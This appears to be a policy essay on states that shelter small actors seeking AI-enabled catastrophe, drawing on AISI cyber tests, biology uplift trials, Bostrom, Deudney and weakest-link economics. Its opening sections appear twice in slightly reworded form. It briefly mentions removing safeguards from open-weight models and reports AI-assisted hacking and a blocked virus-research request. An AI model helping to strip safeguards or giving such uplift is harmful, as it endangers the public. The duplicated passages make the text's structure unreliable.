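# States That Shelter Dangerous AI Actors: Closing Havens Without Rule by the Strongest

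## Why one state that shelters dangerous actors can defeat everyone else's restraint

A haven is a territory where small actors can prepare catastrophic harm and no authority is likely to stop them. Small actors are any non-state actors, including individuals, companies, cells, and criminal or terrorist groups. Writers on terrorism have argued about havens for decades. The subject has now entered the debate over artificial intelligence because AI may give small actors destructive power that until recently only governments had. Governments could agree to control that power, each on its own territory, but any state that cannot or will not do its part would be a weak point in the agreement. Most of the work on havens concerns that state, which is called the host. It covers how to recognise, help and pressure the host, and whether anyone may use force against it without giving the strongest country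 a licence to intervene where it likes.

Suppose that an AI model can guide five people with little training through making a virus that could start a pandemic. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 192 require developers to lock down the model, require sellers of synthetic DNA to check who is buying, and have their police follow up failed checks. One member does none of this. The five people move there, rent a laboratory and make the virus, which spreads to other countries after they release it.

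Economists call protection of this kind a weakest-link good, a shared benefit whose level depends on the smallest contribution. The 192 careful states bear the burden of their controls and are still exposed. Their controls even cause relocation, in which dangerous actors move themselves, or just their work, to the least controlled territory. The controls do give some protection, since moving abroad costs money and leaves traces, and many would-be attackers never leave home. Whether that protection is enough depends on how much harm five people can do.

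### How near the capability is

No small group has yet caused a catastrophe with AI. The evidence on how far off that is looks different for hacking than for biology.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's test ranges, is a simulated company network with no planted way in. The two OpenAI models started on one machine connected to the network, with no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest cost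 about $50. No model had got through AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

The conditions made the job easier than a real attack would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the other conditions that helped the models. Nobody, human or AI, was responding to the break-in. The testers had turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly with the simulation. A wrongly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and the network was small, with no real users or cloud services. However, AISI thought that a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve the results.

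A haven would change only some of these conditions. It would help a group get a model without safeguards, because with no police to disturb it, the group could take its time stealing one or removing the safeguards from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It would not affect the defenders, who are in the victim's country.

The significance of the AISI result depends partly on definitions. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber risk if, for example, it can attack hardened targets from start to finish with new strategies, given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks its result supports that rating for both models. The testing firm Irregular was more cautious about the earlier one. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems" but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI also did not test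 whether a model that can break into one company could cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down the power grids of several countries at once.

Criminals' existing use of weaker models supports the same conclusion as the tests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company, which develops the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reported that these included an "exploit foundry" run by Chinese undergraduates, and summarised the findings as showing that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once held over lone criminals. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that high-risk actors are now distinguished from low-risk ones by orchestration, meaning how well they organise the work, rather than by technical skill. A small group can have that organising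 ability, although Anthropic's evidence covers only its own users, and only those it caught.

The best direct evidence in biology is a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work out for themselves a series of tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had the best language models of mid-2025, without the filters that screen out dangerous questions. The core sequence was completed by 5.2% of the group with AI and 6.6% of the group without, a difference well within chance. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps, and a pooled estimate put the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range (0.74 to 2.62) that includes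 no benefit.

Hands-on skill may protect us less than many readers took this result to prove. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. One task depended on choosing the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17, which is desk work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, and only 12 finished the task, so poor lab technique looked like the cause. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces with the right method. Twelve out of 29 is 41%, a respectable rate for beginners. Much of the trouble came from bad advice, and the paper reports that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

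Two other works give some support to this view. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue from long laboratory experience that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills. There is also an ambiguous real case. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, describes a request that Anthropic's systems refused, for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Someone applying for a grant expects an institution to pay, so this case differs from that of five people in a rented room.

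In the trial, five of the 76 people without AI still finished the core sequence in eight weeks, with unlimited attempts and access to a laboratory. They worked with a harmless virus, and a dangerous one would be harder. A haven offers time, equipment and freedom from interruption, which help a group whether or not its AI is any good.

### Why almost every state may not be enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known version of the general argument. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to build. Luckily, it turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Bostrom considers what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Secrecy would have failed sooner or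 later, because other physicists would have had the same idea, and a ban on glass would have come too late. Extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have destroyed city after city.

Bostrom calls a technology like that a Type-1 vulnerability. It is so destructive and so easy to use that devastation becomes extremely likely in what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That is roughly the world's present condition: states cannot reliably watch and stop every small group on their territory, no dependable mechanism settles global problems when vital security interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

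If anyone in the residual who gets the chance will use the technology, safety requires policing good enough to deny all of them the chance. Each state polices its own territory, but the damage crosses borders. Even excellent policing in nearly every state leaves everyone exposed to whoever works in the remaining one, and if the technology is dangerous enough, no state can be allowed to fail. Better policing at home is therefore not enough, and some form of global governance has to make sure that every state polices well enough.

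A free, well-run country can also be a haven. Bostrom compares one that declines to adopt the surveillance the technology calls for to a failed state that shelters terrorists. Both pose the same danger to everyone outside. Many decent parliaments would vote down the extreme version of this surveillance that Bostrom sketches, in which everyone wears a tag around the neck fitted with cameras and microphones, and officers look into whatever the software flags.

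How much of this applies to AI depends on where the technology falls on Bostrom's scale. He notes that ease and destructiveness trade off. If anyone could make a thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, one haven would be fatal. If a small bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to make, the world might get by with a haven or two. Evidence from the laboratory trial and from AISI suggests that AI in late 2026 is more like the second case but is moving toward the first, faster in hacking than in biology. Vulnerabilities can also close once protection becomes affordable, as Bostrom says. A world with quick vaccines and well-defended networks could tolerate more havens than ours. Bostrom treats his hypothesis as open but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

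The comparison with the failed state is where I think most readers should slow down.

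## Why one state that shelters dangerous actors can defeat everyone else's restraint

A haven is a territory where small actors can prepare catastrophic harm and no authority is likely to stop them. Small actors are anyone other than a state, including individuals, companies, cells, and criminal or terrorist groups. Writers on terrorism have argued about havens for decades, and the subject has now entered the debate over artificial intelligence because AI may give small actors a destructive power that until recently only governments had. Governments could agree to control that power, each on its own territory, but any state that cannot or will not do its part would weaken the agreement. Most of the work on havens is about how to recognise, help and press such a host state, and whether anyone may use force against it without giving the strongest country a licence to intervene where it likes.

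Suppose an AI model can guide five people with little training through making a virus that could start a pandemic. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 192 require developers to secure the model and sellers of synthetic DNA to check who is buying, and their police investigate failed checks. The remaining member does none of this. The five people move there, rent a laboratory, and make and release the virus, which spreads to other countries.

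Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link good, a shared benefit whose level depends on the smallest contribution. The 192 careful states remain exposed despite their controls. Those controls even push dangerous actors, or just their work, to the least controlled territory, an effect known as relocation. The controls still provide some protection, because moving abroad costs money and leaves traces, and many would-be attackers never leave home. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm five people can do.

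### How near the capability is

No small group has yet caused a catastrophe with AI. How far off that is looks rather different in hacking and in biology.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about two OpenAI models. Zero Energy is a simulated company network and the hardest of AISI's test ranges. AISI had not planted a way in. The models started on one machine connected to the network, without login details, and had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run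 cost about $50. Until April, no model had got through even AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

The conditions made the job easier than a real attack would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the other conditions. No human or AI responded to the break-in. The testers had turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly with the simulation. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and the network was small, with no real users or cloud services. However, AISI thought that a bigger budget or a human steering the model could improve the results.

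A haven would change only some of these conditions. It would help a group get around safeguards, because without police interference the group would have more time to obtain a model that lacks them, either by stealing one or by removing the safeguards from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It would not affect the defenders, who are in the victim's country.

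How much the result shows depends partly on definitions. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber risk if, for example, it can use new strategies to attack hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks its result supports that rating for both models. The testing firm Irregular, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was more reserved about the earlier model. It found a meaningful risk to real systems, but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Breaking into one company is a crime but not a catastrophe, and AISI's test did not measure whether the models could go on to, say, shut down the power grids of several countries at once.

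Criminals' current use of AI supports the same conclusion as the tests. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reported that one was a workshop for hacking tools run by Chinese undergraduates, and summarised the findings as showing that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once held over lone criminals. In a separate study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in how well they organise the work, and no longer in technical skill. This evidence covers only the misuse that Anthropic catches among its own users, but a small group can have the organising ability it describes.

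The best direct evidence in biology is a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to work out, on their own, a series of tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had the internet, and the other half also had the best language models of mid-2025, without the filters that screen out dangerous questions. In the AI group 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps, though, and a pooled estimate put its success on a typical task at about 1.4 times the other group's, with a range (0.74 to 2.62) that includes no benefit.

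Bad advice from the AI explains at least part of this result, though some readers took it to confirm that hands-on skill is the real barrier. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. One task required choosing the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17, which is desk work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, so when only 12 finished the task, poor lab skills looked like the cause. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces with the right method. Twelve out of 29 is 41%, a respectable rate for beginners, though the people who chose badly might have failed at the bench as well. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes in that advice.

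Other work suggests the same. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue from long laboratory experience that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills. Trained scientists have used AI to create new viruses, and Guerra argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* (2026) that this is a reason to build defences now.

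*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a real but ambiguous case in which Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application was for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Someone who writes grant applications expects an institution to fund the work, so this case differs somewhat from that of five people in a rented room.

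In the trial, five of the 76 people without AI still finished the core sequence, which used a harmless laboratory virus. They had eight weeks, unlimited attempts and access to a laboratory. A haven also offers time and equipment, along with freedom from interruption, and these help a group whether or not its AI is any good.

### Why almost every state may not be enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to build. Luckily, it turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to make. Bostrom considers what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Secrecy would have failed eventually, because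 other physicists would have had the same idea. A ban on glass would have failed too, because pieces of it would still have been everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed city after city.

Bostrom calls such a technology a Type-1 vulnerability, meaning that it is so destructive and so easy to use that devastation becomes extremely likely in the "semi-anarchic default condition". That is roughly the world's present condition. States cannot reliably watch and stop every small group on their territory, and they have no dependable way to solve global problems when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population,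 or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

If everyone in the residual would use the technology given the chance, safety requires policing good enough to deny all of them that chance. Each state polices only its own territory, but the damage crosses borders. Excellent policing in nearly every state therefore still leaves everyone exposed to whoever works in the remaining one, and if the technology is destructive enough, not even one state can be allowed to fail. Better policing at home is not enough, so some form of global governance has to make sure that every state polices well enough.

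A free, well-run country may decline to adopt the surveillance needed to control a dangerous technology. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters terrorists, since both present the same danger to everyone outside. Many decent parliaments would vote down the extreme version of surveillance he sketches, in which everyone wears a tag around the neck fitted with cameras and microphones, and officers look into whatever the software flags.

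How much of this applies to AI depends on where the technology falls on Bostrom's scale, in which ease of use and destructiveness trade off. If anyone could make a thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, one haven would be fatal. If a small bomb took five semi-skilled people a year, the world might get by with a haven or two. On the evidence so far, AI in late 2026 looks more like the second case, though it is moving towards the first, and faster in hacking than in biology. Affordable protection can also close vulnerabilities, so a world with quick vaccines and well-defended networks could tolerate more havens than this one. Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as open, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

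The comparison with a failed state deserves more suspicion than the rest. Neighbours run the same risk whether the host has no police or has a parliament that forbids its police to investigate, but it does not follow that they may treat the two alike. If a stronger state could override that parliament whenever it judged the danger great enough, the host's people would live under what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls domination, subject to a power to interfere that they cannot check. Coercion by a stronger state acting on its own unchecked judgement is hegemonic intervention. Someone has to be able to deal with the last state that shelters dangerous actors, and Bostrom's argument leaves open who.

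### Anarchy, hierarchy and mutual restraint

In *Bounding Power*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney draws on a tradition he calls republican security theory, which offers an answer to that question. "Republican" here refers to republics, not the American party. In an interview, Theory Talks' *Theory Talk #60*, Deudney describes republics as associations that rest on popular sovereignty and whose members limit one another. The theory's main claim is that security means avoiding the extremes of both anarchy and hierarchy. In anarchy, the absence of any authoritative order, the danger comes from one's neighbours. In hierarchy, order through subordination, it comes from the ruler.

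Deudney coined the word "negarchy" for an arrangement between the two, which is easier to call mutual restraint. Each party limits its own power because the others accept limits too. His historical example is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. The Union had no monopoly of legitimate force, so it was not quite a state, and its members had too little autonomy to count as a system of separate states. It ended in civil war, which is a reason to use the example with caution.

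Deudney applies this to the whole planet because of technology. He argues that people need common government over the area within which they can easily do each other grave violence. When armies walked, that area could be a city and its fields. Gunpowder, railways and bombers each made it larger, and nuclear missiles extended it to the whole globe. Deudney concludes that a mutually restraining world government is now necessary for security, by which he means a union with limited powers, not one state that rules the rest. In the interview he adds that the speed and interdependence of global life make the planet resemble a town. A town does not let one street opt out of the fire code or leave enforcement to the biggest household, and the same reasoning applies to havens.

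A federal-republican order would be a union of self-governing polities under common law, with divided and limited powers and no ruler over the whole. It would be hard to establish. A Carnegie Council review, using nuclear terrorism as its test, raises the question of how the world could reach such a government without the violence and rigid hierarchy that the theory is meant to avoid. Havens pose another problem for the theory. States can restrain each other because each has something to lose, but an apocalyptic cell has joined no union and fears no retaliation, so mutual restraint can reach it only through its host state.

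### Four kinds of host

Hosts fail to control dangerous actors for different reasons, and the remedies that might work depend on the reason. An incapable host would stop the five people with the virus but lacks the means. Its health ministry doesn't know about screening DNA orders, and it has no laboratory that could tell a vaccine strain from a weapon. A permissive host could stop them but doesn't, out of indifference, profit or fear. For example, the laboratory pays its rent, or its owner has friends the interior minister doesn't want to anger. A complicit host knowingly helps the group or uses it, perhaps as a deniable weapon against a neighbour. A refusing host openly rejects or abandons the agreed controls, on principle or out of self-interest. Bostrom's free country is one example, and another is a government that abandons the controls to attract business that stricter states have driven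 away.

Real governments don't fit these categories neatly. A state may have an incapable police force and a complicit intelligence service, and scholars still disagree about how far the Taliban's Afghanistan was merely permissive towards al-Qaeda before 2001. The categories are also hard to tell apart from outside. If nobody is arrested, the cause could be a shortage of detectives or a bribed minister. A complicit host has a strong incentive to appear incapable, because it would then get money and training instead of sanctions. A refusing host is easy to identify, provided there is an agreed control for it to refuse.

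### The rules that a haven would break

As of December 2026, there is hardly any such control. No worldwide agreement sets a binding limit on AI that a haven would breach. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since 2024, commits the states that join it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it doesn't limit what a model can do. Older law covers some of the outcomes. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires every state to have laws that stop non-state actors from making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A host that ignored the five people's virus would violate the resolution, but a host that ignored the model that taught them how to make it probably would not.

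The closest thing to a new rule is a British proposal. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Its four guardrails are that humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Only the last concerns small actors, and the announcement does not cover what happens when a state cannot or will not comply. It does offer other countries AISI's expertise, which could help a state that is unable to police the actors it hosts.

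Britain's proposal for an international agreement still faces obstacles. Britain wants the agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it is asking other states for commitments that it has not yet written into its own law. AISI has also told the government that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), which makes it hard to specify what a compliant state would have to do. Britain also needs the United States and China on board, according to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026). Those two are the states best able to act alone against a haven, so a compact without them would leave them to decide which states count as havens.

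## Calculating how much one haven adds to the risk

The weakest-link rule is only one way that states' efforts can combine. If the efforts simply add up, one lax state among 193 is a small loss. Economists have studied these possibilities since the 1980s, often for flood walls and farm pests, and their formulas apply fairly well to policing. Putting numbers into them suggests that a lax state is a limited danger until people start moving to it.

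### Four ways in which efforts combine

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the efforts of the n members of a group, and X the protection they all share. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways the efforts can determine X.

In the ordinary case, the total is the sum of individual contributions, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. If villagers fill sandbags for a single wall, its strength depends on the total number of bags, so a villager who stays at home leaves the wall slightly weaker.

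In the weakest-link case, the total equals the smallest contribution, X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). Hirshleifer's example was a dike around a circular island, with each family looking after its own stretch. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so a family gains no extra protection for anyone by building higher than its neighbours.

In the best-shot case, the outcome is the largest individual contribution, X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). For example, when several laboratories look for a vaccine, one laboratory's success serves everyone.

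Real problems rarely depend only on the lowest effort. The economists Daniel Arce and Todd Sandler therefore prefer a softer version of the minimum, which they call a weaker-link good, where the lowest effort counts most, the next lowest somewhat less, and so on. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, give pest control as an example. The field that nobody sprays does the most to bring the insects back, but spraying the other fields still saves some crops. They also list protection against computer viruses and enforcement of treaties against smuggling.

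A short correction to the 1983 article, Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), supplies a formula that fits. Rank the efforts from smallest to largest and give each a weight:

X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with w₁ the largest weight and each later one smaller.

This is the sum if every weight is 1, and the minimum if w₁ is 1 and the others are 0. In Arce and Sandler's example, two members can each contribute up to two units. When one has contributed one unit and the other none, each gets a benefit of 2. A second unit from the first member would raise that to 3, while a unit from the other would raise it to 4.

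### How restraint unravels

Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, prove that under the pure minimum, any level of effort is stable if all members match it, from zero up to the level that the least keen member would choose for itself. No member gains by doing less than the others, or by doing more, since the extra effort adds no protection. All members would be better off at the top of this range, but even if none is selfish, they can end up at the bottom because each doubts the others. If one member is certain to contribute nothing, zero is the only stable level.

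Experiments suggest that doubt about what others will do is usually enough to make coordination fail in large groups. Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* describes a game in which each player picks an effort from 1 to 7 and is paid according to that number and the lowest number in the group. If everyone picks 7, each earns 90 cents. A player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 loses 30 cents, and picking 1 guarantees 30 cents. Weber compiled results from earlier studies, taken after five rounds. Of 37 pairs, 86% were at 7. Eight of the ten groups of six had fallen to 1, as had all 14 groups of eight or more.

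These players could not talk to each other, whereas governments talk all the time, though Weber notes that large groups have trouble coordinating even when they can communicate. In his own experiment, he started with two players and added others a few at a time, up to twelve. When the newcomers had seen the results of earlier rounds, several groups stayed above the lowest level, and some stayed at 7. No group that began with twelve players stayed above the lowest level, and neither did any whose newcomers had not seen those results. An agreement on AI might likewise hold better if a few states began it and others joined after watching it work. But every player in Weber's experiment earned more when the group did well, which is not true of a complicit host.

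Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, show the same unravelling with airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 was in a bag that another airline had accepted and transferred. Suppose an airline without baggage screening has a 1 in 10 chance of a disaster that costs it 1,000. Screening removes that risk, so it is worth 100, and the airline buys it at a price of 95. Now suppose a partner airline doesn't screen and has a 2 in 10 chance of passing on a bomb. The first airline then suffers the disaster in a fifth of cases whatever it does, so its own screening is worth only 80 and it stops buying, which means that either both airlines screen or neither does.

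With many airlines the effect has a limit, because a transferred bag can end up on only one of them. By Kunreuther and Heal's formula, screening keeps at least 37% of its value for an airline at a very large hub where nobody else screens. A virus that spreads between people has no such limit, since it can reach every country. In a later article with the same title, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) find situations in which the incentive to protect oneself falls towards zero as the number of unprotected parties grows. Alexander Hamilton saw something similar among the American states of the 1780s, where some states failed in their duties and others copied them.

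This reasoning assumes, as Kunreuther and Heal state, that one disaster is as bad as several. That assumption fits an airline that a single bombing would bankrupt. If the harms add up, the first airline's screening still prevents its own expected loss of 100, whatever its partner does, so it has no reason to stop screening. How far a haven weakens other states' reasons for restraint also depends on whether the harms add up.

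### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Nobody knows how many serious attempts at catastrophe small actors make in a year, or how many the police stop.

Assume that there are 200 states and that each sees one serious attempt a year on average, with the attempts coming at random and independently of each other. The authorities everywhere stop 999 in 1,000. The expected number of successes is 200 × 0.001, or 0.2 a year. If E is the expected number, the chance of at least one success is 1 − e^(−E), where e is about 2.718, and this gives 18%. (Over ten years it would come to 86%, which is one reason not to take the inputs for a forecast.)

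If one state becomes a haven and stops only half of the attempts on its territory, it contributes 0.5 expected successes a year and the other 199 states together contribute 0.2. The total is 0.7, which makes the chance of at least one success 50%. If every state had exactly one attempt each year, rather than one on average, the chance would be 59%. Either way, the haven contributes two and a half times as much as all the other states together.

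If a tenth of the actors elsewhere then move to the haven, about 20 join the one already there. Half of the resulting 20.9 attempts succeed, and total successes rise to 10.6 a year.

| Case | Attempts in the lax state | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No haven | 1 | 0.2 | 18% |
| One state stops only half | 1 | 0.7 | 50% |
| A tenth of actors elsewhere also move there | 20.9 | 10.6 | Nearly 100% |
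| They move, but nine in ten attempts there fail for want of something from outside | 20.9 | 1.2 | 71% |
| They move, but the haven stops 90% | 20.9 | 2.3 | 90% |

The appearance of a lax state added half a success a year, and when a tenth of the actors moved there, that added about ten more. If only 1% of them moved, two people or groups would arrive, and the expected number of successes would still rise to 1.7 a year, with an 82% chance of at least one.

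The number of successes in the haven is the number of attempts made there, multiplied by the share that the host fails to stop, multiplied by the share of the rest that can get everything they need. A group may need an ingredient, a machine or a service that only careful states supply. If nine in ten attempts fail for lack of it, the haven's successes fall by nine-tenths without any further effort by the host. To get the same reduction by policing, the host would have to stop 95% of attempts instead of 50%. Because the three factors multiply, modest progress on two of them can greatly reduce successes. If the host stopped 90% of attempts, and nine in ten of the rest failed for lack of something from outside, the total would fall to 0.4 and the chance to 32%, even with all 20 newcomers.

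The factors also affect each other in ways the example leaves out. People move to a haven because it is lax, so a host that stopped 99% of attempts would probably attract far fewer people than one that stopped half. Better policing would then both stop more attempts and attract fewer people. A shortage of outside supplies might also deter people who knew about it before they moved.

The example also shows when the careful states have reason to give up their controls. If all 200 states were as lax as the haven, there would be 100 successes a year. With one haven and a tenth of the actors moving there, there are 10.6. The careful states' controls therefore prevent nearly nine in ten of the catastrophes, unlike in the example of the dike on the island. If one catastrophe is as bad as ten, however, the controls achieve almost nothing, because at least one success is almost certain with or without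 them.

The incentive to improve changes in the same way. If the 199 careful states eliminated their own failures, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would fall from 18% to about zero without a haven. With a haven that attracts nobody, it would fall from 50% to 39%, a smaller gain for the same money. Once a tenth of the actors have moved to the haven, the gain is too small to notice. This gives a finance minister a respectable argument for cutting the budget if the aim is to prevent a first catastrophe, but not if the aim is to reduce the number of catastrophes.

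### How readily actors move

Relocation makes most of the difference, so it matters how often it happens. Terrorists, at least, probe governments for the weakest defence and then send their best team to exploit it, according to Sandler (2003) in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*. He adds that defenders need luck every day because an attacker needs it only once.

Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2009), in *The Interplay Between Preemptive and Defensive Counterterrorism Measures*, turn this into a model of two countries that face the same terrorist group. If the group has no preference between them, the chance that an attack falls on the home country is

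p = a_F / (a_H + a_F),

where a_H is the home country's spending on defence and a_F the foreign country's. Equal spending gives each a chance of one half. If the home country triples its spending and the other does nothing, its own chance drops to a quarter and its neighbour's rises to three-quarters. The total number of attacks stays the same. Each country therefore spends too much on pushing attacks towards the other, and each spends too little on weakening the group itself, because that would protect both.

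This model describes attackers choosing where to strike, but a haven is where they prepare, and their victims may be anywhere, including the country they left. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler partly allow for this, since the countries in their model also have people and property abroad. The more a country has abroad, the less it gains by deflecting an attack, and by their formula the gain disappears if harm abroad hurts it as much as harm at home. A pandemic comes close to that case, so a state that drives a group of virus-makers over the border isn't much safer, and may be less safe if the neighbour's police are worse.

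Online fraud gangs have recently moved in response to the police. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime found that police pressure had pushed Southeast Asia's industrial-scale scam compounds into other parts of the region, and that they kept reappearing in new business parks built for the purpose, according to Scoop's *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*. Dawn reported that Thailand had cut power, fuel and internet supply to areas with compounds on its border with Myanmar, and that the gangs shifted towards remote places with weak government and much corruption. These gangs have money and staff and expect to go on earning for years, so moving is worth it for them, but it may not be for five people who want to do one terrible thing.

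Computing work can move too, though the best-known case is weaker evidence than it looks. In June 2021 China banned Bitcoin mining, the energy-hungry computing that keeps the currency running. Rauchs (2021) reported in *Geographic shift* that by the end of August the United States had the largest share of mining, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia. According to Blockworks' *China's Global Bitcoin Hash Power Slips to 0%, Here's Why*, the United States' share of the world's mining power rose from 16.8% to 35.4% between April and August, Kazakhstan's from 8.2% to 18.1%, and Russia's from 6.8% to 11%, while China's fell to practically nothing.

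These figures are weak evidence of a mass migration within months. China had held 46% in April, and if its miners had all switched off without moving, every other country's share would still have grown by a factor of about 1.85. The American share would have reached 31%, the Kazakh share 15% and the Russian share almost 13%, which is not far from what happened. China's share had also been falling before the ban, from 75.5% in September 2019, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*.

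The next set of figures, which runs to January 2022, is better evidence of movement. Worldwide mining power had recovered by then, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance put China's share at 21%, after a sudden rise in covert mining. Other countries therefore had 79% of the recovered total, against 54% before the ban. Some of this was surely new equipment, so the figures do not show how much of the work moved. They do show that a large part of it stayed in China in secret, and that the country that gained most was the United States, which is not a lawless place. For AI, this suggests that work forbidden by one state may go to a respectable state that permits it, which in this setting would be a refusing host, and that the state with the strictest ban may still have much of the work going on in secret.

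None of these cases gives a rate for people who want to cause a catastrophe, so the tenth in the example is a guess. The true figure could be far lower if most such people are isolated, poor or under surveillance. It could be higher for work that needs no travel, because someone can rent a server abroad from home.

### When one haven is enough

A haven is a true weakest link when three conditions hold together. One successful attack must do about as much harm as many, so that careful states reduce the harm only a little by preventing the others. Actors, or their work, must be able to move freely and find what they need on arrival. And defences in the victims' countries must be too weak to contain an attack once it starts. Overall protection is then close to that of the least protective state.

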